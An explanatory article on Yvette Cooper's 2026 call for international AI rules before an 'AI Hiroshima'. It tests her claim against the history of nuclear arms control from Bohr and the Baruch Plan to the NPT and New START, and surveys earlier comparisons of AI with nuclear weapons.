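# Yvette Cooper's "AI Hiroshima" warning and the comparison with nuclear governance

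## What Cooper wrote in July 2026

On 6 July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then the United Kingdom's foreign secretary, called on governments to agree international rules for artificial intelligence before the technology causes a disaster. She compared AI to nuclear weapons, saying that states reached agreement on those only after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. "We cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima before we act," she wrote in *Britain’s place in the new world order* (2026), an essay for The World Today, the magazine of Chatham House, a foreign-affairs institute in London.

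Cooper's essay is about Britain's position in a more dangerous world, and only part of it concerns AI. She opens with war in Europe, cyber-attacks, smuggling gangs and a closed strait that raises petrol prices in Britain. She broadly recommends working more closely with Europe and forming new partnerships outside the big trading blocs. Only members and subscribers can read Chatham House's back issues, so most readers have seen the AI passage through the press. News agencies quoted it from a statement released before the essay, and Cooper expanded on it in an interview with the Guardian.

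Headline writers shortened her phrase to "AI Hiroshima". She never defined it, but in her argument it fairly clearly means a disaster caused by AI that is so plain that it forces governments to agree rules. On Cooper's account, governments adopted nuclear rules in response to a harm, and she wants them to adopt AI rules before one happens.

### A minister with two weeks left

Cooper became foreign secretary in a reshuffle in September 2025 (The National, 2025). By the time her essay appeared, the government she served in was near its end. Keir Starmer had resigned as prime minister on 22 June, leaving Andy Burnham "likely on course" for Downing Street, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). The National's *Will Burnham appoint 10th foreign secretary since Brexit* (2026) discussed Cooper as a possible chancellor under Burnham, and The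 Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules* mentioned reports that David Miliband would replace her as foreign secretary.

Burnham took office on 20 July, and the UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists Ed Miliband as foreign secretary. Cooper became health secretary the same day, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Yvette Cooper named health secretary* (2026). Chatham House has since changed the byline on her essay to "Former foreign secretary", though the page summary still gives her old title. The essay was not binding, so any force it had as British policy then depended on other people.

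Cooper had been making much the same case about AI before Starmer resigned. At the start of June she visited China and raised AI safety with the foreign minister, Wang Yi, and the vice-president, Han Zheng. The Independent's *Yvette Cooper vows to continue raising Jimmy Lai case with Chinese government* (2026) reports that she said afterwards she wanted "global standards on AI security and safety involving the United Nations", and likened them to the international standards on nuclear security. The Next Web treated her July essay as, "among other things, a marker of ambition", which may be fair to a sweeping foreign-policy statement published during a change of leader but does not explain the AI passage very well.

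In June, Cooper used nuclear standards as an example of rivals cooperating, because Britain had worked with China on them despite "differences of view". In July she added Hiroshima to the comparison, along with the claim about when cooperation comes.

Her interest in AI seems to have grown quickly. In April, in her *Foreign Secretary Mansion House address to City of London 2026*, a long survey of British foreign policy, she spoke of "rapid technological change" but did not name AI. Three months later she told the Guardian that AI would become "the dominant foreign policy issue" of the next two years.

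### The argument

Cooper sees benefits in AI as well as dangers. In Shenzhen, on the same June trip, she toured a laboratory of the Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Society, where her hosts showed her uses in healthcare and power grids. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK Foreign Secretary Warns World Cannot Wait for 'AI Hiroshima'* reports that she was impressed by what AI and robotics can do in life-saving medicine, but worried about what they will do to warfare, crime and social cohesion. She wrote that countries can take the opportunities only "if there is sufficient international consensus on how to approach safety and guardrails".

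The danger she describes is people misusing AI against other people. "We are already in a world where we have malign actors," she told the Guardian, in remarks that GMX's *Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper warns AI poses 'Hiroshima' threat without global rules* quotes. She gave the examples of hybrid threats (hostile acts, such as sabotage or disinformation, that stop short of open war), state-backed criminal groups, extremists and terrorists. Her examples did not include an AI system that its own developers can no longer control, which is what many researchers fear most.

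Two recent warnings gave Cooper some support. A United Nations panel on AI had just warned that the gap between what the systems can do and the methods for managing their risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had said that AI-powered cyber-attacks could be months away. Bernama's *UK's Cooper*, which carries the British agency report, includes both warnings alongside hers.

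Cooper saw "clear parallels" with the consensus on nuclear safety that Britain had helped to build after the Second World War. She credited that consensus with accords that let countries develop nuclear power while containing nuclear weapons, so the precedent fits her point about benefits as well as her point about danger. "But there are no such agreements between global powers on AI," she wrote. In her account, "international agreement came only after the world saw the terrifying power" of the bomb and asked what would happen "if it fell into the wrong hands". She wants a similar agreement on AI without such an event happening first.

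Cooper proposed that the United States, China and the other leading AI countries agree on safety principles now, and that Britain bring them together. "I believe we have to put our convening power to work," she wrote. She cited the summit at Bletchley Park as evidence that Britain has this power.

### The Bletchley Park summit

On 1 and 2 November 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government held an international meeting on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the country house north of London where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the meeting as "the first of its kind". It focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

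James and Suleiman (2023) reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* that 28 countries and the European Union agreed a joint text on the first day. The United States and China were among them. PBS's *Nations pledge to work together to contain ‘catastrophic’ risks of artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes Sunak calling the agreement "a landmark achievement".

Bletchley is good evidence for part of Cooper's argument, because the United States and China signed the same statement on catastrophic risk without an AI disaster forcing anyone to attend. It is much weaker evidence that states will accept rules before a disaster. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* says that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems". It encourages them to be open about their plans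 for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities, but a company that ignored this would not have broken any rule.

Cooper wrote that there were "no such agreements" on AI, which makes sense only if the Bletchley Declaration does not count as one. She must therefore have wanted something stronger than what Britain obtained in 2023, though it is hard to say how much stronger.

### What she left open

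Cooper called for "guardrails", which in policy discussions can mean anything from a company's internal code of conduct to a treaty. She meant safety principles and standards that countries would agree on, but in the passages the press quoted she did not say what any of those principles would be. They might require developers to test models before release, forbid certain military uses, or limit the size of the largest systems, and the United States and China would be agreeing to something very different in each case.

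She also did not say whether an agreement would be legally binding. A declaration like Bletchley's takes two days and places few demands on its signatories, whereas a binding treaty takes far longer and governments would have to ratify it and comply with it. She did not say who would check that countries were complying, or what would happen if one of them cheated. In June she had spoken of "involving the United Nations", which is at least a hint about institutions, but the July quotations do not repeat it.

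The demands Turner previewed in *UK Gov Steps Up Action on AI Security Risks* went much further. He reported that Cooper would call for "binding international guardrails", stricter testing of language models before release, and the sharing of information about AI threats among allies, and he quoted from what he described as the draft of a speech. The agency reports, which quote the essay itself, contain neither that quotation nor the word "binding". Until someone produces the draft, it is safer not to attribute these demands to her.

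Cooper did not say what would qualify as an AI Hiroshima. A cyber-attack that cut off a country's electricity for a week might, and so might an epidemic that terrorists started with a model's help. It is less clear whether she would include a disaster in which a system did harm that nobody intended. Her references to "malign actors" and "wrong hands" suggest not, but the Bletchley Declaration mentioned "misuse and issues of control" together. Without a definition, governments can keep treating each new incident as less serious than an AI Hiroshima, and people who want rules can claim that one has already happened.

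### Needing Washington while expecting less of it

Elsewhere in the essay Cooper gives advice that fits poorly with her plan for AI. "We should no longer expect the US to play the role it once did," she wrote, adding that Britain would be stronger if it depended less on any single ally. In April she had called the American alliance "deep and indispensable", but she also spoke then of changing American priorities, so the July statement is more a shift of emphasis than a reversal.

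The Next Web pointed out that shared AI rules are hardest to get in a world where the United States pulls back. This doesn't strictly contradict Cooper's plan, because she was talking about America as the guarantor of European security, and a country can give up that role and still sign an AI agreement that suits it. But her plan needs the American signature, and Britain has little to offer in exchange.

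Westminster Brief's *Topical Questions* reproduces an exchange in Parliament in mid-June that illustrates the imbalance. An MP asked about an order to the American company Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government replied that the models had gone offline worldwide, that it respected "a decision for the US Government", and that the episode showed why Britain needed more control over critical technology of its own. Britain's part in the restriction was to stay in touch with American officials.

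The same session touched on Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, which begins in January 2027 and is the country's next chance to act as convener. The minister listed priorities including open trade and "future industries" but did not mention AI safety. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) has since urged the government to use the presidency to seek global guardrails, provided it gets the United States and China on board, which was also the condition in July.

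### A claim about timing

Many people encountered Cooper's argument as a different claim, that AI is as dangerous as the atomic bomb. The Guardian used the comparison as a measure of danger in its headline, *AI poses ‘Hiroshima’-style threat to humanity without global rules, says Cooper*, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East wrote of a "Hiroshima-level threat to humanity".

In the quoted sentences, Cooper says that agreement on nuclear weapons came late, after Hiroshima had made governments act, and that agreement on AI should come early, before a comparable event. The Next Web read her this way: "Rules should come before catastrophe, not after it."

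Someone can accept Cooper's claim about danger or her claim about timing without accepting the other. A city can require fire escapes before its first big hotel fire without expecting destruction on the scale of Hiroshima, and someone who thinks the worst AI accident would kill hundreds of people could still want the rules first. Someone else might believe that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons but that governments will never restrain it until it has hurt them, and so think Cooper's hope about timing is naive. A rebuttal or defence of Cooper that addressed only whether AI is as dangerous as the atomic bomb would miss most of what she argued.

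Cooper's argument still assumes something about the scale of the harm. "We cannot afford to wait" is true only if the first disaster would do too much harm to justify waiting to learn from it. For small harms, waiting is often sensible because regulators can see what goes wrong and write better rules. Cooper also made one direct statement about scale. The Star's *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026), which carries extracts from the news agency Bloomberg, quotes her as writing that AI may become the "greatest security challenge of the next decade". This tentatively ranks AI above other security challenges, which is a much weaker claim than an estimate that AI could do what the bomb did.

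Her claim about timing also depends on history, particularly on the word "only". If governments agreed on nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima, then governments left to themselves will probably wait for the disaster, and a foreign secretary has reason to plead with them not to. The precedent would support a different conclusion about what moves governments if the bombing did less to produce the agreements than she suggests, or if they came so much later that something else must have caused them.

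## How nuclear agreements came about

The argument over how to control the atomic bomb began more than a year before anyone had built one. Scientists asked the American and British governments to seek an agreement first, and the governments refused. Cooper's account leaves this out because it starts at Hiroshima.

### The refusals of 1944 and 1945

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England that Britain and the United States were working on a bomb. He foresaw an arms race after the war and thought the Allies should agree on controls while they were still fighting on the same side. He urged Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a history of the early control plans written with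 AI in mind. In a July 1944 memorandum, Bohr warned that without an agreement, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". He later published the passage in an open appeal, *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950).

His plan was for scientists to exchange information freely and for governments to give each other some guarantee of common security, but he did not explain who would inspect what or what would happen to any existing bombs. By March 1945 he had added that every major industrial and military plant would have to be open to international control, and that a standing committee of experts would recommend changes to the rules as the science advanced.

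Roosevelt and Churchill had already turned Bohr down, although he had left his meeting with Roosevelt believing that he had made an impression. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, they initialled a short secret note, the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944). In it they rejected the suggestion of telling the world about "tube alloys", the British code name for the project, with a view to an international agreement. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

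Very few people knew of this refusal. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the note, so Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask London for one. Churchill sent a photograph of the note with a covering letter, which the State Department later printed as *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

Bohr's approach could well have failed. Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, Soviet physicists were already at work, and Stalin might well have joined talks while building a bomb anyway. But the American and British governments never made him the offer, because they preferred to keep the secret and their lead. The events of 1944 therefore can't show that rivals are unable to agree before a disaster.

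Seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, tried again in June 1945. They thought the way America first revealed the bomb might decide whether anyone could ever control it. *The Franck Report* (1945) argued that if the bomb destroyed a Japanese city without warning, other countries would find it very hard to trust American proposals for abolishing such weapons. It recommended a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. America could then say, "You see what weapon we had but did not use."

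The Franck Report also said that if a race was inevitable, America should delay its start, because new production methods would give it a substantial stockpile within five or six years and rivals would start more slowly if they were unsure that a bomb would work. Without an agreement, the report said, the race would be on "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to make up the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

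These recommendations did not persuade Stimson and his advisers, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011). Some scientists believed nearly the opposite. Leo Szilard, one of the seven scientists in Franck's group, asked Edward Teller to support a protest against the bomb's use. Teller declined, replying that their only hope was to put the facts before the public and convince everyone that the next war would be fatal, and that "for this purpose actual combat use might even be the best thing" (*Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*). Of the people who argued about the bomb in 1945, Teller comes closest to Cooper's account, in which people act once they have seen what the weapon does. But he thought no agreement could outlaw a single weapon, and hoped instead that the sight of this one would turn people against war altogether.

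The Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt and Churchill signed in August 1943, barred the United States and Britain from using the bomb against a third party without each other's consent. Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson gave Britain's consent at the Pentagon on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test. The minutes of the Combined Policy Committee (1945), the body that ran the joint project, record it in a few lines. Stimson told the same meeting that if Stalin pressed for details at the coming summit in Potsdam, the president might decline to give them. At Potsdam, Harry Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt, avoided telling Stalin clearly what the Americans had.

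Cooper credits Britain with helping to build the nuclear consensus after the war. British leaders had helped to reject an earlier attempt to build one, and had then agreed to the bombing of Hiroshima, which she names as the turning point.

### Sixteen months of trying

For a few months after August 1945, events largely fit Cooper's account. On 15 November, Truman, British prime minister Clement Attlee and Canada's Mackenzie King called for a United Nations commission to work out how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses and remove atomic weapons from national arsenals. Stalin agreed to the commission in December. The UN General Assembly created it in its first resolution on 24 January 1946, less than six months after Hiroshima.

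In January 1946 the State Department appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official. The committee turned to a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, came out in March. It argued that inspectors could not police atomic plants belonging to rival states. Instead, it proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous activity itself, leaving national governments with power stations and research. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that no single country would be left holding most of them if the system broke down. The United States would hand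 over its bombs and factories in stages.

Zaidi and Dafoe think officials could take such a plan seriously because the bomb was so spectacular and because the war had left people feeling that ordinary politics had failed. Scientists had also formed an effective lobby. This is the best evidence for Cooper's version of events, since hardly anyone would have proposed international ownership of uranium mines in 1938.

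Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress liked, to present the plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report, so he rewrote it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). His version returned mining and refining to private companies, promised swift punishment for violators, and removed the veto on atomic matters for the Soviet Union and the other permanent members of the Security Council.

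Five days later Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union with a plan that put disarmament first. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, the veto would stay, and each state would punish violations under its own laws. Only the United States had any bombs, so it alone would have had to disarm. The commission voted on Baruch's plan in December 1946, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, which amounted to a veto.

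The two sides spent much of the time in between arguing about the veto, which probably mattered little. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that a country that broke the treaty would wreck cooperation at the UN whatever the voting rules, and the others could then do as they liked.

The order of the steps was a much harder problem. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, while the Americans kept their bombs and gave up little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, both unknown to Washington. The United States was asking to see them before deciding whether to keep playing. A plan that began with American disarmament would have exposed the United States in the same way. Zaidi and Dafoe add a difficulty that better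 drafting could not have removed. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have opened a closed country to its main rival, which Stalin regarded as a grave danger in itself.

The Americans also felt little urgency. They had seen the Hiroshima bomb end a war, and no other country had such a weapon. Most officials expected the monopoly to last many years, and a joke went round Washington that the Russians couldn't deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. By mid-1946 the administration had given up on agreement and, like the Soviet side, was negotiating for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the talks failed for so many reasons that clearer and better-informed policy would not have saved them.

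Allied cooperation fared little better. At Hyde Park in 1944, Roosevelt had promised Churchill full collaboration on atomic energy after Japan's defeat. State Department minutes show that American, British and Canadian officials later discussed a new text to replace the Quebec Agreement. Most members of Congress knew nothing of Roosevelt's promise. On 1 August 1946, just under seven weeks after Baruch's speech, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act (the McMahon Act), which barred Americans from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country, including Britain.

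Britain had already told the Combined Policy Committee that it would open its own research establishment covering all aspects of atomic energy. In January 1947, Attlee and a handful of ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb, fourteen months after he had signed a call to eliminate such weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and Britain tested its first in October 1952. There were fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949, and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

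### Twelve, eighteen and twenty-five years

The accords on nuclear power and weapons that Cooper praised came long after Hiroshima. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear material, took effect on 29 July 1957, almost twelve years after the bombing. American, Soviet and British ministers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, the day before the bombing's eighteenth anniversary. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections, opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970, nearly twenty-five years after the bombing. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972.

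President Eisenhower proposed what became the International Atomic Energy Agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953. By then the United States had lost its monopoly on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had exploded a bomb that used some thermonuclear fuel four months earlier, Britain had tested an atomic bomb, and several countries were building reactors or planning to. Since the United States could no longer keep the technology to itself, Eisenhower offered to share its civilian uses under supervision, and suggested that governments give some of their uranium to an international agency. He also wanted to tell the public something more hopeful than the size of the American arsenal.

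Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of lecture notes, groups Eisenhower's speech with the two plans of 1946 and raises the question of what danger each was meant to control. The answers differ greatly. Oppenheimer's group wanted to stop governments from making bombs at all, while Eisenhower left the existing arsenals alone and dealt mostly with other countries' reactors. His agency was far more limited than the authority proposed in 1946, but it kept some elements of the earlier plans. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the first bombs were built, counts today's nuclear safeguards as part of Baruch's legacy.

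The test ban grew out of an accident. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had expected a yield of about six megatons, but it reached fifteen, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive ash fell on the people of nearby atolls and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of the crew died that September. A month after the explosion, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, and in Japan tens of millions of people signed petitions against nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks in 1958 and stopped testing while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States followed.

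In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two governments came closer to nuclear war than they had ever been. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that December that the time had come to end nuclear tests for good. The following summer their negotiators met in Moscow and agreed on a treaty in less than two weeks. They managed this by leaving out underground tests, because the two sides had failed to agree on inspections. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from outside. Both countries went on testing underground for more than a quarter of a century.

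The test ban came nine years after a fallout accident and nine months after a near-war. Hiroshima had happened earlier still, and the negotiators were not trying to prevent a repeat of it.

Although the NPT fits Cooper's history least well, it may support her argument better than the other agreements do. Ireland began pressing for such a treaty at the UN in 1958. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. Between those tests, Kennedy said publicly that he was haunted by the thought of fifteen or twenty-five nuclear powers in the 1970s. Despite their rivalry, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted West Germany or many smaller states to have the bomb. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons renounced them in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

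The governments that negotiated the NPT feared a world of twenty or thirty nuclear states. That had not happened when the treaty was written, and it still hasn't. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. To that extent the NPT is preventive. Although it came after Hiroshima, governments accepted its rules because of a forecast and a few early signs, without waiting for another country to acquire a bomb under lax rules and use it.

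### What Hiroshima changed

One could read all this as a delayed effect of the bombing. On this view, Hiroshima made agreement possible, though not quick. It showed every government and newspaper reader what a nuclear war would be like, and later negotiators took that knowledge for granted. Zaidi and Dafoe list the "visceral example of danger" among the features of the nuclear case that a future technology may lack.

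The best support for this reading is an unwritten norm against using nuclear weapons. No country has used one in war since Nagasaki. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist, argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation cannot explain this by itself, because the United States also held back in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, against opponents who could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. She thinks leaders came to see the bomb as a weapon that a decent country does not use, and that protest movements, diplomats and smaller states worked for years to persuade them. When Truman told reporters in November 1950 that he was considering using the bomb in Korea, Attlee flew to Washington within days.

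In Tannenwald's account, the taboo did not follow automatically from the use of the bomb. A Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombing. Ten years later Eisenhower still said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets as one would use a bullet. There is also some doubt about how strong the norm is. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which bombing an Iranian city would save the lives of 20,000 American soldiers, and most approved of the attack. The norm seems real among officials and diplomats but weaker among voters. Building it took decades of work after Hiroshima.

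The other reading is that Hiroshima mainly started a race. Zaidi and Dafoe state that the bomb's use sped up the Soviet programme and restarted the British one. Governments agreed to limits only after later scares, and once neither superpower could hope for a large, lasting lead. In 1946 any agreement would have required the United States to give up its monopoly or the Soviet Union to accept permanent inferiority. By 1963 each could destroy the other's cities, even though the Americans had several times as many warheads, and a test ban required about the same sacrifice from both sides.

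This second reading explains the dates much better. If the sight of Hiroshima had been enough to bring about an agreement, it should have done so in 1946, when the memory was fresh, the United Nations was new, and there were few bombs to dismantle. This reading also explains why the treaties that succeeded were much more modest than the failed 1946 plan.

But it is easy to overstate. Franck's group expected an arms race to follow any demonstration of the bomb, even on a barren island, unless it led straight to an agreement, so the destruction of a city may have affected the pace of the race more than whether it happened. Their more specific fear was that a surprise attack would destroy trust and ruin the chances of agreement. That is hard to test because relations with Moscow had been getting worse since early 1945 for other reasons. Hiroshima also made the later scares more alarming. The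 Lucky Dragon's crew were Japanese, and the petition movement held its first world conference in Hiroshima in 1955. Fallout from Bravo would have alarmed people in any case, but probably less if nobody had ever seen radiation sickness in a bombed city.

### A deliberate act of war

The bombing of Hiroshima was also deliberate. The United States dropped the bomb on an enemy city with Britain's consent, and by the city's own estimate about 140,000 people had died by the end of 1945. The bomb worked as its makers intended, and officials in Washington did not conclude that the project had gone wrong.

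Hiroshima was an attack, and people draw different lessons from an attack than from an accident. After an accident, the owners of the technology usually have reason to want it made safer, because it has hurt their own people or embarrassed them. After a successful attack, the attacker knows that the weapon works and its rivals conclude that they need one. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain behaved roughly this way between 1945 and 1952, and the United States, the country best placed to lead the talks, had itself used the weapon.

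Cooper's worry about AI in "the wrong hands" concerns deliberate attacks, so Hiroshima is a fitting comparison in that respect. Yet she expects her AI equivalent to shock governments into agreement, and a deliberate attack by a major power could instead make other countries rush to match it. A terrorist attack might have a different effect, since every government would be on the same side. For an accident, Castle Bravo is the closer precedent. Its designers misjudged what they had built, and the fallout harmed bystanders. It led to a partial test ban, but only nine years later and after a near-war. Governments have sometimes moved faster. They signed two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, but these did not limit weapons.

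### Arms control in 2026

New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian deployed long-range warheads at 1,550 each, expired on 5 February 2026. Its expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a limit on such weapons for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). They also mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

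Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for the time being, but Washington wanted a better agreement that would include China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026: *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

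On 19 November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on the same sentence 41 years earlier to the week, as Croucher (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date for it and announced no arms-control talks. China still rejects three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) explains. Trump also said that he and Xi thought guardrails for AI were a good thing. Cooper had used the same word, and Trump was no more specific about it than she was.

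The test ban, the NPT and the IAEA are all still in place. The agreements that directly restrained the strongest powers have lapsed, though not because people forgot Hiroshima. They depended on two rivals who each thought they gained from a limit. China's growing arsenal and the collapse of relations between Washington and Moscow have made such agreements much harder to reach.

### Whether agreement came "only after" Hiroshima

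Cooper is right that nuclear agreements came after Hiroshima, but they could hardly have come before it. The first nuclear test took place on 16 July 1945, only three weeks before the attack. An earlier agreement would have had to cover a weapon that did not yet exist and that almost nobody was allowed to know about. Bohr could not make his case in public. Governments today have had years of public argument about AI and can try the products themselves, so the failure to agree in 1944 is weak evidence that they must fail now.

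Cooper's wording also suggests that the bombing brought about agreement, which the historical record contradicts. Hiroshima gave governments a reason to talk, and they produced a remarkable plan, but it had failed within sixteen months. The treaties she admires were responses to later events, some of which killed few or no people. The states that signed them gave up much less than the planners of 1946 had asked for.

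None of this weakens her advice, and some of it makes the advice more urgent. The nuclear case does not show that a government can accept one disaster and rely on getting good rules afterwards. A government that used it as a precedent for waiting would have to expect an arms race after the disaster, and then another decade or two before the first binding limits.

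## Earlier comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons

The comparison was already widespread when Cooper used it. Analysts have also likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and even contact with extraterrestrials, but Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that the nuclear analogy has prevailed over all the others and is now "ubiquitous in government rhetoric".

People use the comparison to mean different things. Some mean that AI is about as dangerous as the bomb. Others mean that their country must build AI first, that the world needs an inspection agency like the IAEA, or, as Cooper does, that governments should agree on rules before a disaster. Someone can hold any one of these views without the others, and officials who want their country to build AI first usually want something very different from those who want an inspection agency.

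### As dangerous as the bomb

Elon Musk wrote on Twitter in August 2014 that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". He made the comparison again in March 2018 at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, saying that nobody would let just anyone build nuclear warheads and asking for a public body to oversee AI developers. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quote him as saying that AI poses a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. In 2023 he founded an AI company, xAI. People who believe AI is extremely dangerous can respond by asking for a regulator or by trying to build it before less careful people do, and Musk has done both.

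The best-known claim about the danger of AI is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. The statement was that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most capable models.

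The statement asked for no particular law, treaty or agency, which must have made it easier to sign. It also ranked priorities without saying that the two dangers were equal, so a signatory could consistently think nuclear war much more likely than an AI catastrophe. This distinction soon disappeared. On 12 June António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told reporters that scientists and experts had declared AI a threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war", according to Creamer Media's *UN chief Guterres backs proposal to form watchdog to monitor AI* (2023).

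### A race to win

American officials have mostly drawn on a different part of nuclear history. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first, in its *2024 Executive Summary*, was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, which the commission defined as AI that is at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

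Under the recommendation, the government would have authority to sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", the highest priority under a system that lets the government make suppliers fill some orders before others. The recommendation included no limits on what the programme could build.

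In February 2025, Donald Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, called AI the next Manhattan Project while speaking outside J. Robert Oppenheimer's old house in Los Alamos, according to Laskey's report for the local paper, *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*. On 28 February, Wright announced the start of "Manhattan Project 2" at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the original project enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. He said it was critical for the United States to win this race as it had won the last one. According to WPLN's *We’re at the start of Manhattan Project 2*, his department would promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge mainly to power AI.

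In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which it says was instrumental to victory in the Second World War and led to the founding of the Energy Department and its laboratories. The comparison probably appeals to an energy secretary partly because his own department grew out of the project, and partly because the project showed well-funded scientists producing something quickly.

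The Manhattan Project is an odd precedent for a race, though. Its scientists started out fearing a German bomb, but the project continued even after Allied intelligence had found, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near having one. China is a much more serious competitor in AI than Germany was in atomic weapons, so the urgency may be more justified this time. But the comparison usually ends with an American victory in August 1945 and leaves out the arms race that followed.

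### An IAEA for AI

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, had proposed an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA by 2021. The idea became famous in 2023, when OpenAI's leaders adopted it. In *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence.

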